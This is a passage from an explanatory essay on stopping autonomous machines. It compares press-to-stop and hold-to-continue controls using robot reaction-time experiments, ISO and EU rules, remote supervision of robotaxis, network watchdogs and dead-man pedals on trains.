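ISO limits both force and pressure, because the same push can be harmless or cause a deep cut, depending on the area of contact. A push of 100 N produces 10 N per square centimetre through a padded surface of 10 square centimetres, but 1,000 N per square centimetre through a metal edge of 0.1 square centimetres. IBF Solutions says the pressure limits matter most for sharp tools and workpieces, and the force limits for broad contact with the arm or padding.

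Stopping a robot arm does not free a hand it has clamped. After the force limit trips, a Universal Robots arm backs off to where it was before the force grew too high. But the ordinary controller makes this movement, and the company says it is not part of the safety function, so the release lacks the safety-rated reliability of the stop.

### One supervisor for many machines

A hold-to-continue switch requires one person per machine to hold it. That is fine while a worker teaches a robot for an afternoon, but it defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine, which people buy so that nobody has to attend to it.

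Driverless taxis already run with far fewer than one person per vehicle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, an average of 34 an hour for each person on duty. If someone had to hold a switch for every vehicle, Waymo would need up to 3,000 people on duty at once, and about four times that many on the payroll to cover nights and weekends.

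The remote staff don't watch the cars continuously. When a car can't resolve a situation, it sends them a question, and the driving software can accept or reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only one team, which is based in the United States and handles crashes and other incidents, can move a stopped vehicle.

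Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A question and its answer therefore spend 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit, plus the time the remote worker needs to think. That is fast enough for advice about a blocked road but too slow to protect a pedestrian who steps off the kerb, so the car has to brake by itself.

Regulators could insist on more supervision. A commentary on the Human Progress website says that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. In the United States, Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. His office found that the delay varied between companies and concluded that each was deciding for itself how much was unsafe. All seven said their vehicles would ignore dangerous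 advice, but the office says a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. The office also argues that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a backup driver.

The lapse model can show the benefits and drawbacks of sharing a supervisor. If a supervisor divides their attention evenly among 40 machines and still lapses a tenth of the time, each machine has their attention for 0.9 ÷ 40 of the time, or a little over 2%. Its average minute is therefore worth almost exactly A.

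| Harm in a dangerous minute | One person holding a switch for one machine | One person with stop buttons for 40 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.89 | −0.97 |

These figures leave out wages. In the first row, the shared supervisor is the better choice if a minute of a person's time costs more than 0.4 (40% of what the machine produces in a good minute). In the second row, the unattended machine isn't worth running, however much it saves on wages. With one supervisor for 40 machines, safety depends almost entirely on the built-in protection.

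The stop button on a warehouse robot moves with the robot. Masao Dohi, a manager at IDEC, says in Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* that a worker may be unable to reach the button while the robot is moving. IDEC sells a system that lets people trigger the stop remotely. After a stop, someone must reset the machine by hand, so that it doesn't restart beside a worker in a blind spot.

### What European law requires

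The EU Machinery Regulation requires different human controls for different situations.

| Machine or situation | What the Regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Most machines | An emergency stop, as a backup to other safeguards |
| Work with a guard removed or a protective device off | Controls that need sustained action, with the risk reduced, or other measures that make the area safe |
| Self-propelled machine that a person walks with | Movement only while the driver keeps acting on the control |
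| Remote-controlled machine | An automatic stop if the driver loses control or a validation signal fails to arrive in time |
| Autonomous mobile machine | A protected enclosure, devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or both |

The rules for autonomous mobile machines, which would include many warehouse robots, come closest to the full press-to-stop case. The machine must perform its safety functions itself, even while someone is giving it orders remotely. If a supervisor is needed, they need not watch constantly, but the machine must alert them to danger. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or send it to a safe position, and only while they can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly.

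The machine must not operate unless this supervisory function is active. This rule adds a hold-to-continue element to a press-to-stop machine, much as a watchdog does.

The Regulation also directs manufacturers to avoid monitoring that requires long concentration. This counts equally against having one person watch with a stop button, since their attention is likely to drift, and against having a therapist hold a switch and watch a knee all day.

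The Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 applies.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, override it, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. These measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. Article 14 therefore describes a press-to-stop control but leaves designers free to add a hold-to-continue control.

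Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The Omnibus also stopped Article 14 from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP points out that the effect will depend on the Commission's wording. In the meantime, a warehouse robot must meet the Machinery Regulation's own rules on stopping, which are more detailed than Article 14.

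Medical devices stay under the AI Act. A knee-bending arm that counts as both a medical device and a high-risk AI system would have to meet Article 14 from August 2028, unless the Commission limits that requirement because it finds that medical device law already gives equal protection.

### A stop that costs less to use

ISO wants people to press the emergency stop without weighing the effects. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that people weigh the effects anyway. The stop can cause a costly interruption and a slow restart, so people tend to avoid it and either let the process run on or find unofficial ways around the problem.

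Herrmann gives no measurements of how often people hesitate to press the emergency stop, but ISO introduced its normal stop partly because people overused the emergency stop. Both could happen, because people may overuse a stop when restarting takes seconds and hesitate to use it when restarting takes an hour.

Herrmann's remedy is "intervenability", a systematic way for people to change what an automated process is doing for a limited time without shutting it down. For example, the driver of a self-parking car who sees a group of small children coming can pause the car until they have passed. The driver could also take over the steering for a while, or tell the car to keep further from a tree on this one occasion.

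The paper, which appeared as a preprint in July 2026, sorts such interventions into six levels by mental effort:

1. pausing the process;
2. taking detailed control for a while;
3. temporarily changing data, a threshold or a rule;
4. changing one of these as an experiment and watching the result;
5. setting a change for some future period;
6. influencing several connected processes and allowing for side effects.

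Herrmann compares the emergency stop with a proposed intervention button for trucks. Some truck drivers switch off their automatic braking when cars cut in from a slip road, because the system may brake when it shouldn't. They sometimes forget to switch it back on. The new button would suspend automatic braking for a set time, then restore it and signal that it is back on.

The timer suits the truck because it restores a protective function when it runs out. On a robot arm, the same timer would restart a dangerous movement. If the arm paused when a patient cried out and started again thirty seconds later, it could hurt the patient again. The pause is worth adopting for machines that act on people, but without the automatic restart.

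Robot makers already have most of what they need for such a pause, since a category 2 stop leaves the motors powered. The Machinery Regulation allows this kind of stop if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. A designer could put a pause button next to the emergency stop, so that a patient who feels uneasy can halt the arm without ending the session.

Herrmann also wants employers to record interventions. If people keep correcting the same thing, someone should change the system permanently. Many employees will only dare to overrule an AI system if their organisation backs them, and making the button easier to press does not guarantee that backing.

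The proposal is untested. Herrmann derived the six levels from a theory of how people plan their actions, without studying users, and acknowledges that nobody has built a complete intervention interface. Laboratory tests would be difficult because people need to intervene mainly in rare situations that researchers cannot easily anticipate or reproduce.

### New tasks, intended contact and missed people

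Built-in limits protect people only in the situations someone chose them for. Speed and force settings that are safe with a foam pad on the end of the arm may be dangerous with scissors. A factory can reassess the settings whenever it changes the tool, but a household robot might pick up scissors when its owner asks it to open a parcel. The Machinery Regulation restricts machines with self-evolving behaviour to a defined task and movement space. A manufacturer who wants a robot to take on any household task would struggle to define either.

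Some limits carry over to a new task. David Brandt of Teradyne Robotics, the group that includes Universal Robots, told Automation World that the company is working on virtual fences that a robot could not cross. He also said that AI is entering safety functions slowly because they have to be deterministic, always giving the same response to the same input, while AI is probabilistic. A deterministic fence could stop a robot from crossing it whatever its AI software commands, but it offers little protection to a patient who has to be inside the fence.

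A new task can begin under hold-to-continue control. Someone can hold an enabling switch during the first runs, while checking the limits, and then let the machine run alone, as factories do once workers have taught a robot its task. This works less well if the machine is given new tasks every day, because someone has to hold the switch for the first runs of each one.

People lose much of the sensor-based protection when a machine's job is to touch them. Speed and separation monitoring can't protect a patient while a robot arm bends their knee, because the arm must be in contact with the leg. Power and force limiting still works, but ISO chose its limits for accidental contact at work. An arm that bends a stiff knee has to push on purpose, and a force that is right at the start of the movement may injure the knee near the end.

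The precision of the force limit also becomes more important. Universal Robots lists a tolerance of 25 N for its limit. An extra 25 N at the ankle, about 40 cm from the knee, adds 10 newton-metres of bending at the knee, which may matter if a surgeon has just repaired the joint. The patient may feel that something is wrong while every measured force is still within its limit, so in this kind of work the human stop has to be more than a backup.

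Sensors can also miss people altogether. Knut Sandven, chief executive of the sensor maker Sonair, told Automation World that most current robots rely on laser scanners that scan a single horizontal plane. Such a scanner can miss a person who isn't standing upright. Sandven sells a three-dimensional alternative, but the problem is easy to verify, since a scanner set at knee height would scan above someone lying on the floor.

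That person may also be unable to reach a button. In the case for press-to-stop, the sensors and the button are two separate layers of protection. If the sensors miss 1% of dangerous events, people fail to press the button in 10%, and these failures are independent, both layers would fail in only 0.1% of events. But a patient who falls when nobody else is in the room may be both hidden from the scanner and unable to reach the button, so both layers could fail in far more than 0.1% of such events.

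Remote supervision has the same weakness when the supervisor relies on the machine to send alerts. A robot that has not detected the patient on the floor will not send an alert about them. A different type of sensor might detect what the scanner misses, and so might a supervisor who regularly checks the camera. However, regular checks reduce the number of machines one person can supervise.

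## How far the machine travels before each control stops it

No control operated by a person stops a machine at the moment something goes wrong, and the machine keeps moving during the delay. Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, splits this delay into five parts: the worker notices the robot arm moving the wrong way, decides what to do, and moves a hand, then the controller processes the input and the brakes stop the arm. Etherton, who worked at NIOSH, the US government's institute for research on workplace safety, was concerned that even a slow arm could crush a programmer against a fixed object before anyone stopped it.

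| Part of the delay | Press-to-stop | Hold-to-continue |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the movement | Needed | Needed |
| Deciding to stop | Needed | Needed, unless the hand reacts by reflex |
| Moving the hand | The hand travels to the button | The fingers open, or squeeze harder |
| Signal and controller | Needed | Needed |
| Braking | Needed | Needed |

A hold-to-continue control reliably removes only the time the hand takes to reach a stop button. This comparison applies only when the person is paying attention.

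### Letting go of a switch

Most of the measurements date from the 1980s, when standards committees were choosing a speed limit for robot teaching. Sugimoto and colleagues ran one of the first experiments in Japan in 1984. Participants pressed a button on a teach pendant to make a robot rise, but the robot came towards them, as if they had pressed the wrong button. On average they responded 0.53 seconds after the robot began to move.

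Two American accounts disagree about how participants responded. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) says that they pushed a stop button. A longer report from the same year, *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987), says that they released a button they were already pressing. The longer report is more likely to be right because it describes the experiment in more detail and explains that participants had to let go to halt the robot. If so, 0.53 seconds is a measurement of hold-to-continue, and a press would have taken longer.

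Response times also varied widely around the average of 0.53 seconds. Helander and Karwan give 1.42 seconds as the average plus two standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.45 seconds. Nobody can respond to a movement before it starts, so a spread that wide means that most responses were quick and a few were very slow. There were only eleven participants: seven male students, three women and one person whom the report describes as "aged". If ten of them had taken 0.4 seconds and the eleventh 1.8, the average and the spread would have been about the same. A designer therefore has to allow for people who respond much more slowly than the average.

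### Reaching for a button

Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed only the hand's movement to the stop button. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 watched an industrial robot repeat a task while they held down a touch pad with three fingers. When the robot made an erratic movement, they let go of the pad and hit an emergency stop button on a dummy pendant. The timer started when they released the pad and stopped when they pressed the button. Each man made 60 stops, three for each combination of two button sizes and ten positions.

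| Position of the button | Half-inch button | One-inch button |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the pendant | 0.120–0.138 s | 0.110–0.121 s |
| Right side | 0.144–0.147 s | 0.138–0.142 s |
| Left side | 0.164–0.169 s | 0.147–0.158 s |
| Top edge | 0.163–0.167 s | 0.156–0.163 s |

The front was the quickest place for the stop button, apparently because the hand could move in one direction. The hand had to change direction to reach a button on an edge. Collins advised makers to put the stop button on the same face as the other keys and make it larger than half an inch.

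Releasing the pad would itself have stopped the robot under a hold-to-continue control. Collins's interval is therefore close to the extra time an attentive person needs to stop the robot with a press-to-stop control, at least when the button is on a pendant they are already holding. In that time, the robot travels about 3 to 4 cm at 25 cm/s, the usual speed limit for teaching, and 22 to 34 cm at 2 m/s.

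Braking adds to the distance under both designs. Rainbow Robotics' *Stopping Time/Distance* lists the company's measurements of category 1 (controlled) stops for seven models at full speed and full reach. The stops took 0.18 to 0.36 seconds, and the arms travelled 6 to 36 cm. Stopping distance also depends on the load and how far the arm is stretched out, according to Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop*, so a builder has to look up the figure for the particular job.

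The next table uses Sugimoto's average as the time to notice, decide and let go. The arm is assumed to brake evenly over 0.3 seconds.

| Part of the stop | Time | Travel at 25 cm/s | Travel at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing, deciding and letting go | 0.53 s | 13 cm | 106 cm |
| Reaching for the button (press-to-stop only) | 0.11–0.17 s | 3–4 cm | 22–34 cm |
| Braking | 0.3 s | 4 cm | 30 cm |

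Reaching for the stop control lengthens the whole stop by between a sixth and a quarter. At teaching speed, the arm travels an extra two finger widths, which could determine whether it traps a hand but usually won't. At 2 m/s, the extra distance is about the length of a forearm.

A button further away costs more. Helander and colleagues estimate the hand's travel time with Fitts's law, a formula from experimental psychology:

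time = k × log₂(distance to the button ÷ size of the button + 0.5)

Here k is a constant of about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. For a 4 cm button one metre from the hand, the formula gives a delay of 0.33 to 0.56 seconds, during which a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 65 to 112 cm. The delay is longer if the worker has to take a step first.

The formula is only a rough guide. It predicts that halving the size of a pendant button adds most of a tenth of a second, but Collins found a difference of at most 0.017 seconds. A hand slapping a raised button may not need to land accurately, so size may matter less than the formula implies.

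Helander and Karwan also studied a factory that used robots to weld steel frames. Operators cleaned the tip of the welding tool about 30 times a day, close to the arm, and could not reach the emergency stop button from where they stood.

### Why people press late

Collins's participants had practised 20 stops, and he had told them that the robot was newly installed and often malfunctioned. They stood behind a plywood barrier, out of its reach. These advantages have little effect on the hand's movement, so his figures are a fair estimate of the difference between the two controls. The figures are almost no help in estimating how long a surprised worker would take to notice a problem and decide to stop the robot.

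Helander and colleagues timed the whole response. Nine men aged 20 to 60 watched a robot arm move to a target and back 20 to 30 times in each trial. The arm went past the target three times per trial, and the men hit a large palm button when it did. They had practised on two overruns beforehand.

| Speed of the arm | Response time | Distance past the target |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | about 0.40 s | 6 cm |
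| 25 cm/s | 0.31 s | about 7.5 cm |
| 45 cm/s | about 0.25 s | 10.9 cm |

Tripling the arm's speed less than doubled the overrun, because people responded sooner to the faster arm. Helander and colleagues attribute this to a faster overrun being easier to see. Their figures, which include a fourth speed of 35 cm/s, show overrun rising in a straight line with speed. That would happen if people noticed the overrun only after about 3.5 cm and then took about 0.16 seconds to respond, whatever the speed. If so, slowing the arm further would help little, since even a very slow arm would travel those first 3.5 cm.

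These men hit a button 0.13 to 0.28 seconds faster than Sugimoto's participants let go of one. That difference is at least as long as the time Collins measured for the reach, so knowing that a fault is coming may save as much time as a held switch does. The comparison is loose because the two laboratories used different tasks.

To explain how people decide, Helander and colleagues use signal detection theory, which describes how someone separates a real signal from similar-looking noise. The worker sees a movement and must judge whether it is dangerous. There are two ways to be wrong. In a false alarm the worker stops a safe movement, and in a miss the worker lets a dangerous one continue. The theory gives the strength of evidence at which a rational worker should press:

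threshold = (1 − p) ÷ p × g

In this formula, p is the share of movements that are dangerous, and g is the worker's loss from misjudging a safe movement divided by their loss from misjudging a dangerous one. A threshold of 10 means the worker should press only when the movement they see is at least ten times as typical of danger as of normal running.

Suppose that one movement in a thousand is dangerous and that a miss is a thousand times worse than a false alarm. The threshold is then about 1, so the worker should press as soon as what they see is more likely to come from a dangerous movement than from a safe one. If a supervisor complains about every interruption and this makes a false alarm feel ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 10. Helander and colleagues warn that pressure to "keep the line moving" can cause misses in this way. A worker with a high threshold may also press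 too late, because an approaching arm provides more evidence the further it comes.

In studies of inspection work, people chose less extreme thresholds than the formula recommends, and Helander and colleagues allow for this. With this adjustment, a worker under pressure would press somewhat earlier than the formula implies. But when a miss would be so terrible that the slightest hint of danger should be enough to make people press, they still wait for stronger evidence.

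Overruns were unusually common in the laboratory. They made up three of about 25 movements, so the factor (1 − p) ÷ p in the formula is about 7. In a factory where one movement in 10,000 is dangerous, the factor is 9,999. With the same stakes, a rational worker would need more than a thousand times as much evidence as a participant in the experiment.

Helander and colleagues offered this account as a framework for future experiments and did not test it in their own trial. It suggests a second advantage of holding, besides the shorter hand movement. A worker who lets go of an enabling switch by mistake can squeeze it again and give a new command, whereas someone has to reset an emergency stop before work can resume. A false alarm therefore causes less disruption with the held switch, which lowers the threshold for stopping. Managers can lower it for either control through their instructions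 to workers and their response to needless stops. Better lighting and training instead make dangerous movements easier to tell from safe ones.

*Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) argues that reaction speed may matter less than whether a busy technician notices the movement at all. Of the 170 robot incidents it cites, 145 resulted from a sudden unprogrammed start, an uncontrolled movement or a machine that nobody had stopped.

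In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) measured some of the conditions that make a robot's unexpected movements harder to notice. Five students and four industrial workers monitored a robot for such movements while doing another task.

- The robot travelled further before they stopped it when it moved faster or when their other task was more demanding.
- A movement at the edge of their vision cost more distance than one in the centre.
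- Light of 10 lux, which is very dim, also lengthened the overrun. Above 100 lux, more light made no difference.
- When the arm stood out poorly from its background, the distance grew more steeply with speed.

Beauchamp's experiment is closer to real work than the others, because participants had another task to do and some of them worked in industry. But none of these studies had more than twelve participants, and most of the participants were young men. Newer experiments mostly study other questions. For example, *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2025 experiment in *Applied Ergonomics*, put 56 people beside robot arms in virtual reality. It found that their ratings of surprise and fear rose with the arm's speed, but it did not measure how quickly they could have stopped the arm.

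### Where the slow-speed limits came from

Based on Sugimoto's result, Japan's industrial safety association recommended in 1985 that robots switch automatically to at most 14 cm/s for teaching. A worker teaching a robot needs to see the tool clearly, which may put their face only 20 to 30 cm from it. At 14 cm/s the robot travels just under 20 cm in 1.42 seconds, so even a slow participant would have stopped it in time.

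The same guidance then let the worker raise the speed to as much as 50 cm/s, which left Helander and Karwan unsure what the guidance required. At 50 cm/s the robot travels 20 cm in 0.4 seconds, which is less than the average response time.

The American robot standard of 1986 set a speed limit of 25 cm/s, and ISO adopted it. Helander and Karwan call this limit "clearly arbitrary" and say that members of the American committee recognised this. Etherton describes it as a speed at which people could recognise a hazard and react to it, which is true of the average person.

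Beauchamp derived a third figure, 17 cm/s, from a statistical model of the overruns in the experiment. This figure also assumes that nobody comes closer than 20 to 30 cm.

| Speed limit | Travel in 0.53 s | Travel in 1.42 s | Time to cover 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cm/s (Japanese guidance) | 7 cm | 20 cm | 1.43 s |
| 17 cm/s (Beauchamp) | 9 cm | 24 cm | 1.18 s |
| 25 cm/s (American standard and ISO) | 13 cm | 36 cm | 0.80 s |

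The committees' figure, 250 mm/s, has outlasted the other two. It is still the speed limit for teaching a robot with the guards open, and *Expectable Motion Unit* (Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) uses it as the general safety limit for teaching collaborative robots. DGUV points out that an arm at that speed will generally only bump a worker who is slow to move away, but it could still pin someone who has a wall behind them.

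Beauchamp recommends 17 cm/s only for robots without dead-man switches, which implies that a held switch makes a higher speed acceptable. The shorter hand movement can't justify that by itself. Going from 17 to 25 cm/s cuts the time the robot needs to cover 20 cm by 0.38 seconds, but by Collins's measurements a held switch saves only 0.11 to 0.17 seconds. The rest would have to come from a quicker decision or a reflex. A held switch is still worth having because it stops the robot in some lapses when nobody would have pressed a button, but that doesn't justify a higher speed.

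All three limits depend on people keeping their distance, and people may stand closer to a slow robot. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment by Nagamachi, a Japanese ergonomist, who asked people to stand as near to an approaching robot arm as they thought safe. At 46 cm/s the median distance was 19.5 cm, which the arm would cover in 0.42 seconds. At 14 cm/s it was 1.3 cm, or 0.09 seconds. Nobody in any of these experiments could have stopped the arm reliably in that time. Helander and Karwan are cautious about Nagamachi's results because the participants were students in a university laboratory, where they may have felt safer than in a factory.

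In the welding factory, operators stood 25 to 50 cm from the welding nozzle when they reprogrammed the robot. Their basic teaching speed was 0.7 cm/s, so the robot would move only about 1 cm during a 1.42-second response. The one close call they reported happened during a power disruption, when the arm suddenly moved downwards. The programmed speed does not necessarily limit a movement like that.

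### How far away a person has to be

When a sensor triggers the stop, engineers can calculate how far away a person has to be for the robot to stop in time. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, the specification on shared workspaces. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, reproduce it:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

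- Sp is the protective separation distance, the smallest safe gap between person and robot when the stop begins.
- Sh is how far the person walks while the system reacts and the robot brakes.
- Sr is how far the robot moves while the system reacts.
- Ss is how far the robot moves while it brakes.
- C is how far a part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Zd and Zr are margins for error in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

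If nobody measures how fast the person is moving, the formula uses a brisk walk of 1.6 m/s straight towards the robot. For example, suppose a robot moves at 0.5 m/s, its sensor and controller need 0.1 seconds to react, and its brakes need another 0.3 seconds to stop it. In those 0.4 seconds, the person walks 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m. The robot moves 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m before it starts to brake and, if it slows evenly, another 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.075 m while braking. The total is about 0.77 m before the three margins are added.

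The person's walking accounts for more than four-fifths of that distance, so slowing the robot reduces it only slightly. At half the speed, the gap would still have to be 0.70 m. Faster detection and stronger brakes help more because they shorten the time the person spends walking before the robot stops.

The next table uses the same sum to compare a scanner with a human watching the scene. It replaces the scanner's 0.1 seconds with Sugimoto's times and adds 0.15 seconds for anyone who has to reach for a button on a pendant.

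| What triggers the stop | Delay before braking | Gap needed, before margins |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.10 s | 0.77 m |
| Average person lets go of a switch | 0.53 s | 1.67 m |
| Average person presses a button | 0.68 s | 1.98 m |
| Slow person lets go of a switch | 1.42 s | 3.54 m |
| Slow person presses a button | 1.57 s | 3.85 m |

Holding shortens the robot's travel by about 30 cm compared with pressing, and the scanner shortens it by a further 90 cm compared with the average person. A working sensor is therefore more important than the choice between the two hand controls for keeping an approaching person away from a moving robot. The difference between an average and a slow person is about six times the difference between holding and pressing.

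A calculated distance still needs checking on the real robot. *Maintain safe distance* (2021), from COVR, a project on safety around collaborative robots, describes a test for this. The tester fastens a measuring wire to the arm, triggers the sensor with an actuator while the robot is working, and records how long the robot takes to stop and where it stops. The tester tries different points along the robot's path, because nobody can tell in advance which point is worst, and repeats the measurements.

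COVR's worked example shows how narrow the margins can be. In the first run the whole stop took 0.49 seconds, so the sensor had to trigger when the person was at least 1.844 m from the starting point of the measurement. The sensor's boundary was at 1.85 m, so the robot passed by 6 mm. In the second run the stop took 0.53 seconds, which raised the required distance to 1.898 m, and the robot failed.

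The formula does not help when the machine is already touching the person. For the arm that bends a patient's knee, the useful measure is how many degrees the joint turns before the arm stops. If the arm bends the knee by 5 degrees a second, it goes 2.7 degrees too far with an average response of 0.53 seconds and 7.1 degrees too far with a slow response of 1.42 seconds. Reaching for a button adds at most 0.9 degrees. At that speed, a therapist who is watching closely could use either control.

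### When the stop has to cross a network

A remote operator's stop command has to travel over a network, and a simple press-to-stop machine keeps running if the command arrives late or never arrives. A hold-to-continue machine stops when a poor connection interrupts the signal, even if the operator is still holding the switch.

However, a held button on the operator's controller does not guarantee this behaviour at the machine. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes two robotic trash barrels that hidden operators steered around public plazas in New York over Wi-Fi. A red button on a moving barrel seemed impractical, so the operators had to hold a gamepad button to drive, and the barrel stopped when they let go.

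In early tests, the robot's motor controller kept carrying out the last command it received. If a barrel robot drove out of range just before the stop command arrived, it kept going, and the operators had no way to contact it. The operator had a hold-to-continue control, but releasing the button sent a message telling the motors to stop, so the system was press-to-stop across the wireless link.

Bu and colleagues fixed this with a watchdog on the motor controller's own board. The operator's system must send commands continuously, even if the command is to stand still, and the watchdog shuts down the motors if none arrives for one second. A watchdog on the operator's side of the link could detect the lost connection but could not shut down the motors.

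Messages can also arrive regularly but be out of date. If commands wait in a queue, the robot may still be working through "drive forward" messages after the operator has let go, and the watchdog won't stop it because messages keep arriving. Bu and colleagues suggest keeping the queue short and discarding old commands in favour of new ones. A stricter design would timestamp each message and ignore any that are too old.

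One second is a long time for a machine near people, because at 1 m/s a barrel would travel a metre after losing contact before it began to brake. A shorter limit reduces this distance but causes more nuisance stops. To estimate how quickly they increase, suppose the operator's unit sends 20 messages a second and the network loses each one independently with the same probability.

| Missed messages before a stop | Time | Travel at 1 m/s | Nuisance stops if 1% are lost | Nuisance stops if 10% are lost |
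|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 s | 10 cm | 7 an hour | about 650 an hour |
| 3 | 0.15 s | 15 cm | 1 in 14 hours | about 65 an hour |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 25 cm | almost none | 1 in an hour and a half |
| 20 | 1.00 s | 100 cm | almost none | almost none |

On the better link, three missed messages would be a reasonable limit. On the worse link, that limit would stop the machine so often that it would hardly move, and the shortest workable limit would be five. Real networks are harder to work with because they lose messages in bursts. A robot that goes behind a building may lose every message for several seconds, and any watchdog with a timeout short enough to protect people will stop it there.

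Repeating the stop message helps a press-to-stop system on a network that loses messages at random. If the operator's unit sends the command 20 times a second until the robot confirms it, and the network loses 10% of messages, the chance of losing all of the first three is one in a thousand. But repetition doesn't help if the link fails completely. A press-to-stop machine then needs a watchdog as much as a hold-to-continue machine does, and with the same watchdog it stops after the same delay.

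Even a link that works well delays the stop twice when a remote person watches for danger, because the picture has to reach them before their command can travel back. At the median delays that Waymo reported in 2026, this would add 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to every stop, or 60 to 100 cm at 2 m/s, whichever control they use. The added time is at least about twice what Collins's participants needed to reach a button. Half of the messages take longer than the median, so a stop command could also take longer.

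A designer who can't improve the link can slow the machine instead. With a one-second watchdog, a robot moving at 25 cm/s travels at most 25 cm plus its braking distance after it loses contact. The robot could drive faster where the connection is good and slow down as messages start to go missing, provided it makes this adjustment itself.

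## Fatigue, collapse and workers who defeat the control

Participants in the timing experiments knew that the robot would soon misbehave, but a therapist or a train driver has to stay ready through thousands of days when nothing goes wrong. Over time, people with a stop button watch less closely, and people who must hold a switch get tired or hold it without thinking. Some workers find ways to bypass the control.

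### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrols were missing targets, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to find out why. An observer sat alone for two hours, watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one a second. Twelve times in every half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer took a double step and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed about one double step in six in the first half-hour and more than one in four after that. *From Mackworth's clock to the open road* (Cabrall, Happee and de Winter, 2016) reviews how later researchers adapted such tasks to study drivers.

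Mackworth's task was harder than supervising a robot in one respect, because a double step was over in a moment. A robot arm moving the wrong way becomes more obvious the further it goes, so a supervisor is more likely to press late than never. But Mackworth's observers had something to respond to every two and a half minutes on average, while a person beside a stop button may wait months.

Partly automated cars now use press-to-stop supervision on public roads. The car steers and controls its speed, and the driver has to watch and step in when it makes a mistake. A British government evidence review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, finds that drivers pay less attention with these systems than in manual driving and generally trust a system more as they get used to it.

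The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, has studied how this develops over several weeks of driving. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, 29 people each drove a Volvo with automated steering for four weeks. Two of the three groups were more distracted with the system on in the second two weeks than in the first. The third group was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). In an earlier study, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers who had used the Volvo system for a month were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

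Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they may choose easy roads where a glance at the phone seems safe. That could explain some of the difference from manual driving, but it is a less convincing explanation for why drivers became more distracted as the month went on.

### A tired hand and a resting leg

Holding a switch gives the person something to do, but it tires them. A muscle that pushes steadily squeezes the blood vessels that supply it, so it tires sooner than one that alternates between work and rest. The more of their strength the person has to use, the sooner they have to let go. Robot pendants therefore have switches that take little force to hold, and people soon hold them without noticing.

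Railways have dealt with this problem the longest. Electric trains need only one person in the cab, so engineers added a dead-man handle or pedal that applies the brakes if that person collapses and releases it. The simplest dead-man pedal works like a two-position enabling switch.

The Tangara trains that entered service around Sydney in 1988 had a more advanced pedal, which had to stay in a middle position. Pressing it too lightly or too hard cut the power and applied the emergency brakes. NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* later measured the forces on six of these pedals. A driver needed 84 to 96 newtons (N) to set the pedal, but it then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 N, the weight of about 4 to 5.5 kg. This gap made the pedal easier to hold on a long journey, but it also meant that an unconscious driver's leg could keep the pedal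 set with only about half the setting force.

Train drivers reported injuries resembling repetitive strain injury from using the pedal system. The force needed to keep the pedal on was about twice the 25 N that DGUV Test now allows for holding a foot switch on an industrial machine. A weaker spring would have strained drivers less, but a limp leg could then have held the pedal more easily. Lowering the pedal's upper limit as well would have stopped the train when a limp leg pushed too far, but also whenever a healthy driver relaxed.

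The weight of an unconscious operator's leg can hold down a dead-man foot pedal. No choice of spring avoids this, because the leg weighs the same when the operator is awake and relaxed. The manufacturer's solicitors told the investigators that nobody could design such a pedal without limitations. A hand switch is better in this respect, since a person who faints usually drops whatever they are holding.

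### The Waterfall derailment

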